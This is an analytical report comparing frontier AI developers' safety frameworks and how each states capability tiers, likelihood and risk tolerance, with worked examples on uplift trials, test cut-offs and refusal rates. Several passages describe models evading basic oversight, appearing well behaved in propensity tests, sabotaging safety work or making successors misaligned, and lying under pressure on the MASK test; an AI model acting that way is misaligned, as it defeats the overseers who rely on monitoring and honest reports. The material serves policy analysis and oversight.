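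Anthropic does not fix in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It writes in its policy that it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" about them, and it relies on case-by-case arguments for safety. This approach resembles OpenAI's holistic judgment. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier threshold for automated research required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also classifies models as a precaution, using phrases in system cards such as "conservatively treated as having" a capability.

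### What Anthropic asks of its risk reports

The policy mentions likelihood in a way that OpenAI's tiers do not. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams "will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This standard concerns the change in a probability, but it gives neither a starting probability nor a figure for "significantly". A rise from one in a million to two in a million could therefore be judged significant because the probability doubled, or insignificant because the increase is so small.

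Anthropic applies its thresholds in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. A Risk Report covers all the company's publicly deployed models and some internal ones, whereas a system card covers one new release. Version 3.4 requires each report to include:

- the absolute risk that remains for each threat model after safeguards;
- an overall assessment of risk;
- an explanation of whether the benefits justify the risks.

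Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy asks for "reasoning and conclusions" about risk levels in Risk Reports but requires no probability, range or scale, so Anthropic can comply by describing risk in words alone. This is a weaker requirement than Anthropic's changelog suggests, where it describes version 3.0 as introducing "Risk Reports that quantify risk across all our deployed models". The Claude Opus 5 system card, which refers to the latest Risk Report for its reasons, calls the remaining catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible", terms the policy does not define.

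Anthropic commits to acknowledging significant absolute risks even when its own marginal contribution is small, which makes its reports more informative. Suppose a terrorist group would have a 1% chance of success with Anthropic's model and, if that model did not exist, a 0.9% chance with a rival's. The absolute risk is 1%, and the marginal risk, the part that Anthropic's model adds, is 0.1 percentage points. A company that reported only the marginal risk could call its model nearly harmless even in a very dangerous world. If Anthropic considers the industry-wide risk high and justifies proceeding partly by its small marginal contribution, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors.

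Under version 3.4, outside reviewers receive a copy of the Risk Report with few or no redactions and publish comments on its reasoning, including any disagreement with its key claims. Anthropic must arrange such a review if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the overall risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, requests one. Anthropic aims to arrange reviews of other reports but is not required to.

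## Reading the frameworks of Google, Meta, xAI and other developers

Google, Meta and xAI have all revised their frameworks since SB 53 took effect. Their 2026 texts are version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), which took effect on 30 June.

| | Version and date | Origin | Law or code it cites |
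|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Voluntary policy of May 2024 | None, apart from a footnote link to Anthropic's post on SB 53 |
| Meta | 2, 7 April 2026 | Voluntary policy of February 2025 | None |
| xAI | 30 June 2026 | Risk policy from before SB 53 | The Code, in footnotes |

Of the three developers, only xAI explicitly ties its framework to SB 53 and the Code. xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025, before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. In the version of 31 December (xAI, 2025), the day before the statute took effect, the company declared compliance with it. The June 2026 version cites the Code in its introduction and follows the Code's order of work.

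Google doesn't designate its framework as the one required by SB 53 or the Code. It has signed the Code, so the AI Office should hold a framework from Google, but that could be a longer or separate document. Version 3.1 of the framework does use some of the Code's terms, such as "post-market monitoring" and "model-independent information".

Meta's framework is probably the one it uses to comply with SB 53, although the text doesn't mention the statute. The framework covers models trained with at least 10^26 operations, and in it Meta commits to giving authorities summaries of the risks from internal use and to explaining its redactions. All three provisions match SB 53. Meta has not signed the Code, so California's law is the likelier reason for them. Meta's earlier Frontier AI Framework cited the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, voluntary pledges that Meta signed in May 2024.

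When reading any of these documents, it helps to ask whether the tiers describe what a model can do or how much risk it poses, whether the developer mentions likelihood, and whether the developer states a risk tolerance.

### Google DeepMind's capability levels

Google DeepMind builds its framework around Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), which are capability thresholds at which a model could, without safeguards, pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026 Google added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), a company post that Google updated the same day, describes TCLs as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner.

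| | Tracked level | Critical level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift for a material risk of attacks that do significant harm | Gives the same people uplift that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber | None | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Harmful manipulation | None | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, with the same result |
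| AI research and misalignment | Understands its situation and evades basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | Has substantially accelerated AI progress; or, at a higher level, can fully automate any Google team that improves AI |

A model can cross one threshold for cyber, one for manipulation, two for CBRN, and three for AI research and misalignment. Google labels the manipulation threshold exploratory.

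Measure 4.1 of the Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so having a single critical level becomes a problem once a model reaches it. Google's public CBRN scale has nothing above its one critical level. According to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), Google had already decided as a precaution that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached a threshold of this kind. Google may include a higher tier in what it sends the AI Office. The public text also has no forecast of when a model will reach the next level.

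Google's definitions for misuse mix capability with risk. They depend on "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm normally means probability times severity. If a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 0.1% to 0.2%, expected deaths rise by 10 a year. The model meets the definition if "severe scale" describes the attack, but it may not if the phrase describes the added expected harm, because 10 deaths may be too few. Google publishes no figure for "severe" and no calculation of expected harm, so a reader can't tell which meaning it uses.

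The baseline for uplift is a world without generative AI, which is close to OpenAI's 2021 baseline. Google uses a different comparison when it decides whether to release a model.

### What happens when a Google model reaches a level

Crossing a line doesn't block a release at Google DeepMind. It changes how much Google has to show before going ahead:

1. Staff run "early warning evaluations", tests built around specific threats, to see how close a model is to each level.
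2. For each CCL, Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the line. A model that reaches the alert triggers a response plan. If Google judges that the model is still far from the CCL and the risks are acceptable, it may move the alert threshold.
3. When a model reaches a TCL or a CCL, Google assesses the residual risk. For a CCL it also prepares a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.
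4. An internal governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

Google automatically deems a model's risk acceptable if the model falls below every capability threshold, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. A small testing error near a threshold can therefore determine whether Google assesses residual risk at all. The alert thresholds give some protection against this.

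When a model has passed a misuse level, Google considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other companies' public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. This reasoning can mislead when several companies use it. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same month, each could correctly say that its own model added little risk given the other's, but an attacker would have had neither model if both companies had held back. When a Google model report calls a risk acceptable, it is therefore useful to check whether the argument relies on Google's safeguards or on a competitor's lack of them.

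Google does mention likelihood, and considers deployment safeguards adequate if "the increase in likelihood of harm" from a release has fallen to an acceptable level. Its risk tolerance is therefore a change in probability, much like Anthropic's recommendation on known weapons. Version 3.1 doesn't specify how large an increase is acceptable, either in numbers or on a defined verbal scale. Google concedes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and writes of balancing safety with innovation.

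*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the tracked levels but criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The framework's new governance chapter supports this criticism, since it is one paragraph long and doesn't identify who decides that a risk is acceptable.

### How Google's misalignment levels gained acceptance rules

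Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) had two critical levels for misalignment. A model at the lower level could understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that Google could not rule out that it would undermine human control. At the higher level, Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's written reasoning. Because Google considered both levels "exploratory and intended for illustration only", it set no acceptance criteria for them, and a model could have reached either without triggering any rule about its release.

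In version 3.1, Google DeepMind turned the lower level into a tracked level with almost the same wording and added an acceptance rule. Google may proceed if safeguards have reduced the residual risk of significant harm to an acceptable level. It may also proceed if it judges the model "very unlikely", a term it doesn't define, to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Outsiders would find this judgment hard to trust, because a model that can evade oversight might also appear well behaved in tests of its propensities.

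The higher level from 2025 has no direct counterpart in version 3.1. The next thresholds above the tracked level now concern how much a model speeds up or automates AI research. A model that could defeat Google's monitoring but contributed little to research would therefore stay at the tracked level, which Google associates with significant rather than severe harm.

OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes apply a threshold as a precaution, and they have to say so in their reports. Google has written the precaution into this definition with the phrase "cannot rule out", so a model can reach the level simply because Google's evidence is too weak to exclude the danger.

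### Meta's outcomes and threat scenarios

Meta works backward from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent. For each outcome, it writes threat scenarios describing events that could produce it, then identifies the capabilities a model would need for each scenario. For example, one outcome is the spread of known, medium-impact biological or chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. In one scenario for this outcome, small groups gain enough scientific ability to carry out complex laboratory work. The capabilities a model would need for this scenario include graduate-level knowledge of biology and chemistry and the ability to explain technical material well to non-experts.

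Version 2 has eight outcomes: three for cybersecurity, three for chemical and biological weapons, and two for loss of control. To qualify, an outcome has to meet four criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can identify a causal path to the outcome and simulate part of it.
- Catastrophic: the effects would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost, without general-purpose AI.
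- Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage comes at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it.

"Plausible" sets no minimum probability. An outcome with a one-in-ten chance and one with a one-in-a-million chance could both be on the list, as long as Meta could describe and simulate a path to each.

Meta's outcomes for loss of control are two failures of oversight: losing the ability to evaluate a model's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta says many of the harms that might follow are unforeseeable, so it assumes that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize". These outcomes give testers something concrete to look for, but Meta does not address how likely a failure of monitoring is to end in disaster.

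Meta's framework has no outcome for harmful manipulation, and SB 53 doesn't require one, though one of the framework's cyber outcomes covers large-scale fraud and scams. The framework also has no outcome for radiological or nuclear weapons, which is harder to reconcile with SB 53 because the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with both. Meta lists them as emerging areas that need more research. It lists nuclear weapons there because, it says, the main obstacle is access to materials rather than expert information.

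### Meta's three risk levels

After testing a model without safeguards, Meta assigns it one of three levels:

| | A model belongs here if | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It shows relevant capabilities but could not substantially contribute to any threat scenario | Deploys it |
| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to a scenario | Deploys it only if safeguards reduce the risk to that of a "moderate or lower" model |
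| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate that risk | Continues development only if catastrophic risks are within acceptable levels, and applies the same rule to deployment as for High |

A model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is a material factor, and uniquely enables the outcome if it is an essential controlling factor. In the passage METR quotes, the 2025 framework defined High by the uplift a model gave toward a scenario, and only Critical required the model to uniquely enable one. The difference between the two tests is large when several models can do the same thing. If an attacker could get equally good help from a rival's chatbot, Meta could have argued in 2025 that its model did not uniquely enable the attack and so was not Critical. Under version 2, the model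 could still be Critical if developing it further could substantially contribute to an attack.

Meta has added a way for a model to reach Critical, but it has also made the consequences of both upper levels milder. According to the changelog, Meta changed the response to a High model from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and the response to a Critical model from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the update, calls the new framework "more rigorous". That is a fair description of the test for Critical, but it doesn't fit the removal of the instruction to stop.

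Meta calls these levels risk thresholds, yet it mostly assigns them by testing what a model can do and, for loss of control, what it tends to do. The definitions don't include how many people would attempt an attack. The Critical level also depends on whether Meta can mitigate the risk, so a model could move from High to Critical because no safeguard works, even if its abilities haven't changed.

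Meta's definition of Critical also includes likelihood, because it covers new catastrophic risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". Meta therefore treats not knowing a risk's probability as a reason for caution, but it gives no probability for any of its eight outcomes. The numeric limits in its framework apply to test results.

Meta's risk tolerance for deployment is easier to apply than Google's. Safeguards must reduce the risk from a High or Critical model to that of a model that could not substantially contribute to any scenario. The tolerance is a tier rather than a probability, and a reader can at least ask whether the evidence in a model report shows that the safeguards meet it. For continued development, the framework refers to both "acceptable levels" and the "moderate or lower" level without explaining whether they are the same.

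Meta calls its model reports preparedness reports. They give the risk level before safeguards and a rating of the residual risk. Meta promises to publish them "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment". SB 53 is stricter because it requires publication before or at deployment.

### METR's sample framework

METR wrote its sample framework in August 2025 from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. It warns that the text may not fully meet the Code and isn't necessarily METR's ideal. The sample is useful for seeing how the Code's structure looks once someone has filled in the tiers:

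| | What the model can do | How testers could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Carry out damaging attacks by itself for no more than human experts would cost | It solves, half the time, challenges that would take a median expert eight hours |
| CBRN | Guide non-experts so well that they are significantly more likely to succeed with a chemical or biological weapon capable of killing more than 100 people | It matches the test results of models that other developers already treat as possibly past a similar line |
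| AI research | Do or greatly accelerate the work of machine learning researchers | It completes, half the time, projects that take experts at least eight hours, or more than doubles researchers' speed |
| Sabotage | Undermine safety-critical work inside the company, for instance by causing its successors to be misaligned | No figure, though METR expects the model to need high reliability on long projects |

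METR leaves a note that the developer should define a measurable tier for harmful manipulation, rather than defining one itself. OpenAI's framework has the same gap, which suggests that the Code's requirement is hard to meet for this risk.

Two people who ran METR's cyber test properly should agree on whether a model had reached the tier. They could more easily disagree about whether OpenAI's "substantial uplift" or Google's "severe scale" applied. But the 50% in METR's test is a success rate on set challenges and doesn't measure the chance of an attack.

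The CBRN tier can be measured less directly. METR compares a model with those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had classified as a precaution, and presumes that a model with similar scores belongs in the tier unless better evidence shows otherwise. A small developer could apply this method without running its own laboratory study, but it would inherit any mistake in the larger companies' judgments, such as excessive caution.

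METR also sets safeguards for each tier and specifies when they must be in place. Before developing a model that reaches the CBRN tier, the imaginary company must protect it against theft by most malicious attackers. Before releasing the model, the company must check the identity of anyone who wants access to its advanced chemical and biological abilities. It must also confirm that thousands of hours of testing have found no universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards whatever the request.

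METR defines the tiers mainly by capability. The CBRN tier also considers likelihood, but only the chance that an attempt succeeds. In METR's summary, the developer compares test results with the tiers, checks its safeguards and applies a safety margin, then proceeds only if it deems the risk acceptable.

### xAI's pathways and acceptance criteria

xAI follows the same sequence as METR's sample but defines much less. It begins with four risk domains: CBRN, offensive cybersecurity, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It describes these as pathways to harm, and lists separately what the harm could affect, such as public health, public security or fundamental rights. A cyberattack that shuts down a hospital would come through the cyber pathway and damage public health. xAI notes that pathways can overlap and that one scenario can affect several of these interests.

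For each risk, xAI gathers information that doesn't depend on the model, tests the model, builds a risk model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and monitors the model after release. The estimation step repeats the main requirement of Measure 3.4 almost word for word. xAI's chapter on risk analysis doesn't include the estimates or a scale for expressing them.

xAI writes that it is "difficult to directly predict the occurrence probabilities" of particular loss-of-control scenarios. This admission is in tension with its promise to estimate the probability of every systemic risk. The two are compatible if xAI estimates the probability of loss of control in rough words, which the Code permits.

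xAI's acceptance criteria are a list of things to consider:

- the risk tiers for each category, with a safety margin;
- the residual risk, including "the scale and probability of harm";
- whether the safeguards are sufficient for the level of risk;
- further evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behavior;
- an overall judgment, which takes into account how reliable the tests were.

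xAI will proceed only if it finds each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. If it doesn't, it may restrict some functions to trusted users, add controls or repeat the assessment. But the chapters on risk analysis and acceptance don't define the tiers or specify how much risk is acceptable. A reader knows what xAI will look at and can't predict the decision.

The lack of defined tiers in xAI's framework matters most for cyber offense. xAI states that frontier models running as agents can already give "meaningful uplift" in developing exploits and carrying out attacks. Such a statement would help place a model in a tier with specified safeguards if the framework had defined tiers, but it has no stated consequence in xAI's. xAI had announced quantitative thresholds in the opening pages of both 2025 versions.

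Parts of the text closely resemble other companies' frameworks. The phrase "the scale and probability of harm" also appears in OpenAI's framework, published a month earlier. xAI's definition of harmful manipulation is identical to Google's, although a footnote credits the terminology to the Code. Companies that use the same sentence may still set different thresholds, since a company could have adopted the wording without the tests used to apply it.

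### Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere and Mistral

The December 2025 edition of METR's comparison of safety policies covers Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Cohere. Google, Meta and xAI have each replaced the version that METR used, so the other four companies may have newer versions too. It is unconfirmed which of the four companies' documents are now used to comply with SB 53 or the Code.

Microsoft's is called the Frontier Governance Framework, the same name as OpenAI's. It sorts models by capability into four levels, which for CBRN weapons are roughly these:

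- Low: the model doesn't respond to questions about CBRN attacks, or responds with public information.
- Medium: it gives some help to a PhD-level expert who is developing a known threat.
- High: it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a novel threat, or to someone with a general science education working on a known one.
- Critical: it gives meaningful uplift to an expert working on a highly dangerous novel threat, or significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person working on a known one.

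The Medium level covers experts and known agents, a combination that OpenAI's tiers handle poorly. At the Low level, a model might fail to respond because it lacks the knowledge or because Microsoft trained it to refuse, and in the second case someone who got past the refusal could still obtain the knowledge. A "Low" rating is therefore informative about capability only if Microsoft tested the model without its safeguards.

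Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework sets Critical Capability Thresholds for CBRN weapons, cyber operations and automated AI research. These thresholds describe capabilities that "could cause severe public safety risks", and Amazon applies safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed one. Like SB 53, Amazon's definition concerns what could happen, and neither that definition nor Microsoft's CBRN scale mentions how likely harm is.

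NVIDIA's Frontier AI Risk Assessment comes closer to rating risk. According to METR, its categories depend on a model's capabilities, intended use and level of autonomy, so the same model could fall into a lower category as a writing assistant than as an agent that operates machinery. Cohere's framework is mostly about other kinds of harm, including malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code, so a low rating from Cohere would not mean that a catastrophe is improbable. METR finds no capability thresholds in either company's document. How the two companies treat likelihood would have to be checked in the documents themselves.

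METR's count of who sets conditions for halting work offers a rough guide to risk tolerance, because a company that will stop at some point has at least implied a limit:

| | Conditions for halting deployment | Conditions for halting development |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No |
| NVIDIA | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No |

A condition for halting can be as vague as "if the safeguards are inadequate", so a "yes" doesn't mean the company has stated how much risk it accepts.

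Mistral AI, a French developer, has signed the Code but isn't among the twelve companies whose published policies METR compared. If Mistral has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office could have its answers to all three questions without the public seeing any of them, because the Code requires a public summary only where necessary.

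## Sorting the numbers that appear in the documents

Three of the frameworks give no percentage, odds or range for the chance that a model contributes to catastrophic harm, with or without safeguards: OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026, xAI's framework of December 2025, and the 30 June 2026 version that replaced it.

All three describe probability in words, without giving figures. In December, for example, xAI concluded that its models "do not substantially increase the likelihood" of nuclear or radiological misuse. A reader can't tell whether "substantially" starts at a 10% increase or a tenfold one.

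NVIDIA and Cohere rate likelihood, NVIDIA in points and Cohere in words. Meta gives no probability for any of its eight catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has more than a dozen percentages between pages 93 and 107, and every one describes a test. Some developer may still have published a probability of catastrophe, since system cards can run past a hundred pages and the figure could appear in a single sentence. Anyone checking a new card can search for "%", "probability", "likelihood", "odds", "1 in" and "out of", then work out what each figure measures.

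In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* graded five developers on whether they stated their risk tolerance as a numeric probability combined with a numeric severity. xAI got half marks, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta got zero. xAI has published three versions of its framework since then, and the two latest contain no such tolerance. Later in 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored all twelve companies it covered below 25% on defining a risk tolerance of any kind.

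The numbers that do appear measure quite different things:

| Kind of number | Example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Harm size | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | How large an event must be to count |
| Research speed | A new model generation in one fifth of the 2024 time | How fast AI development moves |
| Test cut-off | Better than experts on 27 of 33 questions | Performance on chosen tasks |
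| Uplift ratio | 2.53× | The average score with a model divided by the average score without it |
| Safeguard limit | Answers to fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | How often a model answers when it should refuse |
| Risk score | 49 out of 64 | A hazard's rank on the developer's own scale |
| Date estimate | "Between mid-2027 and mid-2028" (invented) | When a model may reach the next tier |

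### Harm sizes

The 50 deaths and $1 billion in OpenAI's framework help define which events the document covers. xAI's December framework has similar figures because it quotes SB 53's definition in a footnote.

Such a figure sets a minimum but no maximum. A chemical accident that killed 60 people and a pandemic that killed 6 million would both qualify, although the pandemic would be 100,000 times as deadly. Even if a reader knew that the yearly chance of an event with more than 50 deaths was 1%, they could conclude only that such events would cause more than half a death a year on average, and the true average could be in the thousands.

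### Research speed

A few capability thresholds include a figure because the capability is measured as a speed. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model can reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement by bringing about a generational improvement (the step from one generation of models to the next) in one fifth of the time it took in 2024. If that step took 20 weeks in 2024, the threshold is 4 weeks. The automated research threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a sustained twofold acceleration.

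Making the same progress in one fifth of the time is a fivefold acceleration, so OpenAI's threshold looks two and a half times as high as Anthropic's. That comparison holds only if both companies measure progress the same way and from the same starting date.

Readers also need to know which activity has sped up. If a model halves the time researchers spend on programming, and programming takes up 40% of a project, the project takes 80% of the time it used to, an acceleration of 1.25 times rather than 2. A developer could truthfully report that its staff program twice as fast and still be far from doubling the pace of research.

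Anthropic wrote in the Claude Opus 4 card that research speed matters for safety because progress could become so fast that its methods for assessing and limiting risk would stop being feasible. It also wrote that there was no "bright line" at which these dangers become concerning. The thresholds of twofold and fivefold acceleration are therefore conventions for when to take stronger precautions and do not estimate the probability of harm.

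### Test cut-offs

Developers often decide in advance what a test score will mean. For Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic had to decide whether each model needed the set of safeguards it calls ASL-3. A low enough score on a test could help rule out the need, while a high one pointed toward it. Three of the biology tests went as follows:

| Test | Cut-off | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology tasks | Below 50% rules out the need; above 80% rules it in | 0.83 on one task, 0.72 on the other |
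| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | Beat experts on 17 of 33 |
| Virology questions with images | The experts' average of 22.1% | Above the experts |

Claude Opus 4 passed the upper cut-off on one virology task, scored between the cut-offs on the other, and fell well short on the weapons questions. Anthropic discounted the image test as saturated, meaning too easy to be informative, because an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had already beaten the experts on it. It also warned that human grading made the scores on the weapons questions unreliable.

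A score can also depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets. The 0.72 in the table is a "pass@5" score, which normally counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts would score about 67% this way. On another Anthropic test, about unusual biological knowledge, Claude Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average but 0.81 when Anthropic kept the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right.

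These cut-offs can show that one model does better than another on the same questions under the same rules, but they don't measure how often a biological attack would happen.

### Uplift ratios

An uplift trial comes closer to real misuse because people take part. Such trials were rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven developers, lists one for Anthropic and none for the other six.

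Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70× |
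| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had set two limits. It said an uplift of 2.8× or less "would keep risk at acceptable levels", while an uplift of 5× or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. It attributed the limits to "our threat analysis" but didn't show the calculation alongside the trial. It conceded that written plans are a much weaker proxy for a real attack, which also takes hands-on skill, materials and persistence. It said it had adopted a similar limit anyway to be conservative.

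Only the 2.8× limit could affect the decision in this trial, because no result could have reached the upper limit. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone in the other group would have produced an uplift of only 4×. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two scores, its maximum was 0.75, which is also too low.

If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the uplift for Claude Opus 4 would have been about 2.86×, above the limit. Anthropic reported a margin of plus or minus 13 percentage points on both averages, so a three-point difference could easily have been due to chance. Groups of 8 to 10 people are far too small to justify the two decimal places in "2.53×".

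Although the 2.53× ratio was within the acceptable range, Anthropic considered it close enough to the limit that it couldn't rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards. It released Claude Opus 4 with them as a "precautionary and provisional action", a phrase Ho and Berg quote in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025). The limit and the result alone would have suggested that the model didn't need these safeguards.

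The ratio shows that people in this trial wrote much better plans with Claude Opus 4 than without it, not that they became 2.53 times as likely to carry out an attack. A plan that scores 63% doesn't have a 63% chance of working, and every participant made at least one error that Anthropic classed as a critical failure. Even a doubling of an attacker's chances would be hard to interpret if we didn't know the original chances.

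### xAI's limits on answers and dishonesty

xAI used to set the clearest numeric limits of any developer discussed here. METR noted in December 2025 that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most others. That month's framework from xAI had two numeric conditions for releasing a model:

- It answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, on a set of biology and chemistry questions that xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio.
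- It is dishonest less than 1 time in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

Both limits applied to a model's behavior on a test. The first set how well safeguards had to hold and covered only biology and chemistry. For cyberattacks, xAI relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests. The second limit was very loose, because a model that lied in 49 of 100 test cases would have met it. xAI treated dishonesty as a sign that it was more likely to lose control of a model, but didn't explain how a rate just below half would keep that risk acceptable.

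The limits were also not absolute, since xAI allowed for cases in which the benefits of a release might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credited xAI for its quantitative thresholds but objected that the company didn't specify how exceeding one would lead to stronger safeguards.

The same limits had applied under xAI's August 2025 framework. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that xAI didn't specify whether the 1-in-20 limit applied when users tried jailbreaks. This matters because people with harmful intentions are the most likely to try jailbreaks. The LessWrong copy adds the case of Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model. xAI wrote that the model's MASK results were not a serious concern because it didn't expect people to use the model as a general assistant, but the framework made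 no exception for programming models.

The 30 June 2026 version of xAI's framework contains neither limit. It refers to risk tiers and unnamed benchmarks but sets no figure that a model has to meet. Readers can therefore compare the results in an xAI model report with a published limit only if the report predates that version.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, falls under the older rules. xAI tested how often the model answered harmful requests and found that it refused "almost all" of them in chat, even under adversarial attack. It also tested the model's resistance to prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads while carrying out a task. A low failure rate on either test is good evidence about the safeguards against that kind of request. It is weak evidence about the number of disasters.

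### From a 5% failure rate to a chance of harm

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 restricted questions and it answers 50 of them. The failure rate is 5% of questions. The test doesn't cover a set period, so this rate is not a chance of harm, which has to be stated over a period such as a year.

The same failure rate can go with very different amounts of danger. Here are two invented years in which people try to misuse this model:

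| | Quiet year | Dangerous year |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | 10 | 1,000 |
| Tries per person | 1 | 20 |
| Chance that a given person gets an answer | 5% | 64% |
| Chance that someone with an answer causes a disaster | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected disasters in the year | 0.00005 | 0.64 |

The 64% is the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries, each with a 5% chance of success. A disaster would happen about once in 20,000 years in the quiet conditions and roughly twice every three years in the dangerous ones. The testers would have reported 5% in both cases, even though the second rate is almost 13,000 times the first.

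The failure rate is still useful for comparing safeguards. If the next version of the model answers 1% of the same questions, its safeguards have probably improved. A 1% rate on easier questions would not reliably show an improvement.

### NVIDIA's and Cohere's risk scores

NVIDIA combines likelihood and severity in a single number, which makes its scale look more like a risk estimate than any test score does. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the company scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying three factors:

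| Factor | What goes into it | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | "Very low", "low", "medium" or "high" probability | 1 to 4 |
| Severity | How long the hazard lasts, plus how suddenly it starts | 1 to 4 |
| Observability | How hard the hazard is to detect, plus how hard it is to predict | 1 to 4 |

The likelihood factor in NVIDIA's scoring table compresses a wide range of probabilities into four steps, and the table doesn't attach a probability to any of them. If "very low" meant one in a million and "high" meant one in two, a "high" hazard would be 500,000 times as likely as a "very low" one but would get only four times the points.

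Severity on NVIDIA's scale leaves out the number of people harmed and the cost. A sudden and permanent injury gets the full 4 points whether it happens to one person or a million, so the scale can't separate a catastrophe from an ordinary accident.

Very different hazards can also have the same score. A hazard with a very low probability but the highest severity and the worst observability scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16. One with a high probability and middling severity and observability scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. A company would probably want to handle these two differently, but someone who saw only "16" couldn't tell them apart.

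In NVIDIA's sample entry, the risk score for a disinformation hazard falls from 49 to 5 once engineers block toxic prompts, limit how fast people can use the model and add a hidden watermark to its output. The scoring table can't produce a 49, and the nearest possible score is 48. The entry is a template, so the error affects no real model. NVIDIA's scores are semi-quantitative, so the fall from 49 to 5 doesn't mean that the safeguards removed 90% of the danger.

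Simkin and colleagues write that the exact quantity of a risk "does not provide much insight" and that comparing risks across models is more valuable. They note that NVIDIA wasn't developing frontier models in August 2025, when the document took effect. A separate NVIDIA rating, from 1 to 5, determines who has to approve a product. Frontier models start at 5, and NVIDIA can lower the rating by restricting what a model is used for, so the rating can't be used to rank unrestricted frontier models against each other.

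Cohere (2025) rates likelihood and severity separately, in words from "low" to "very high". It calls the ratings illustrative and applies them to four harms in business settings:

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory results when summarizing résumés | High | High |
| Insecure code | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Low | High to very high |

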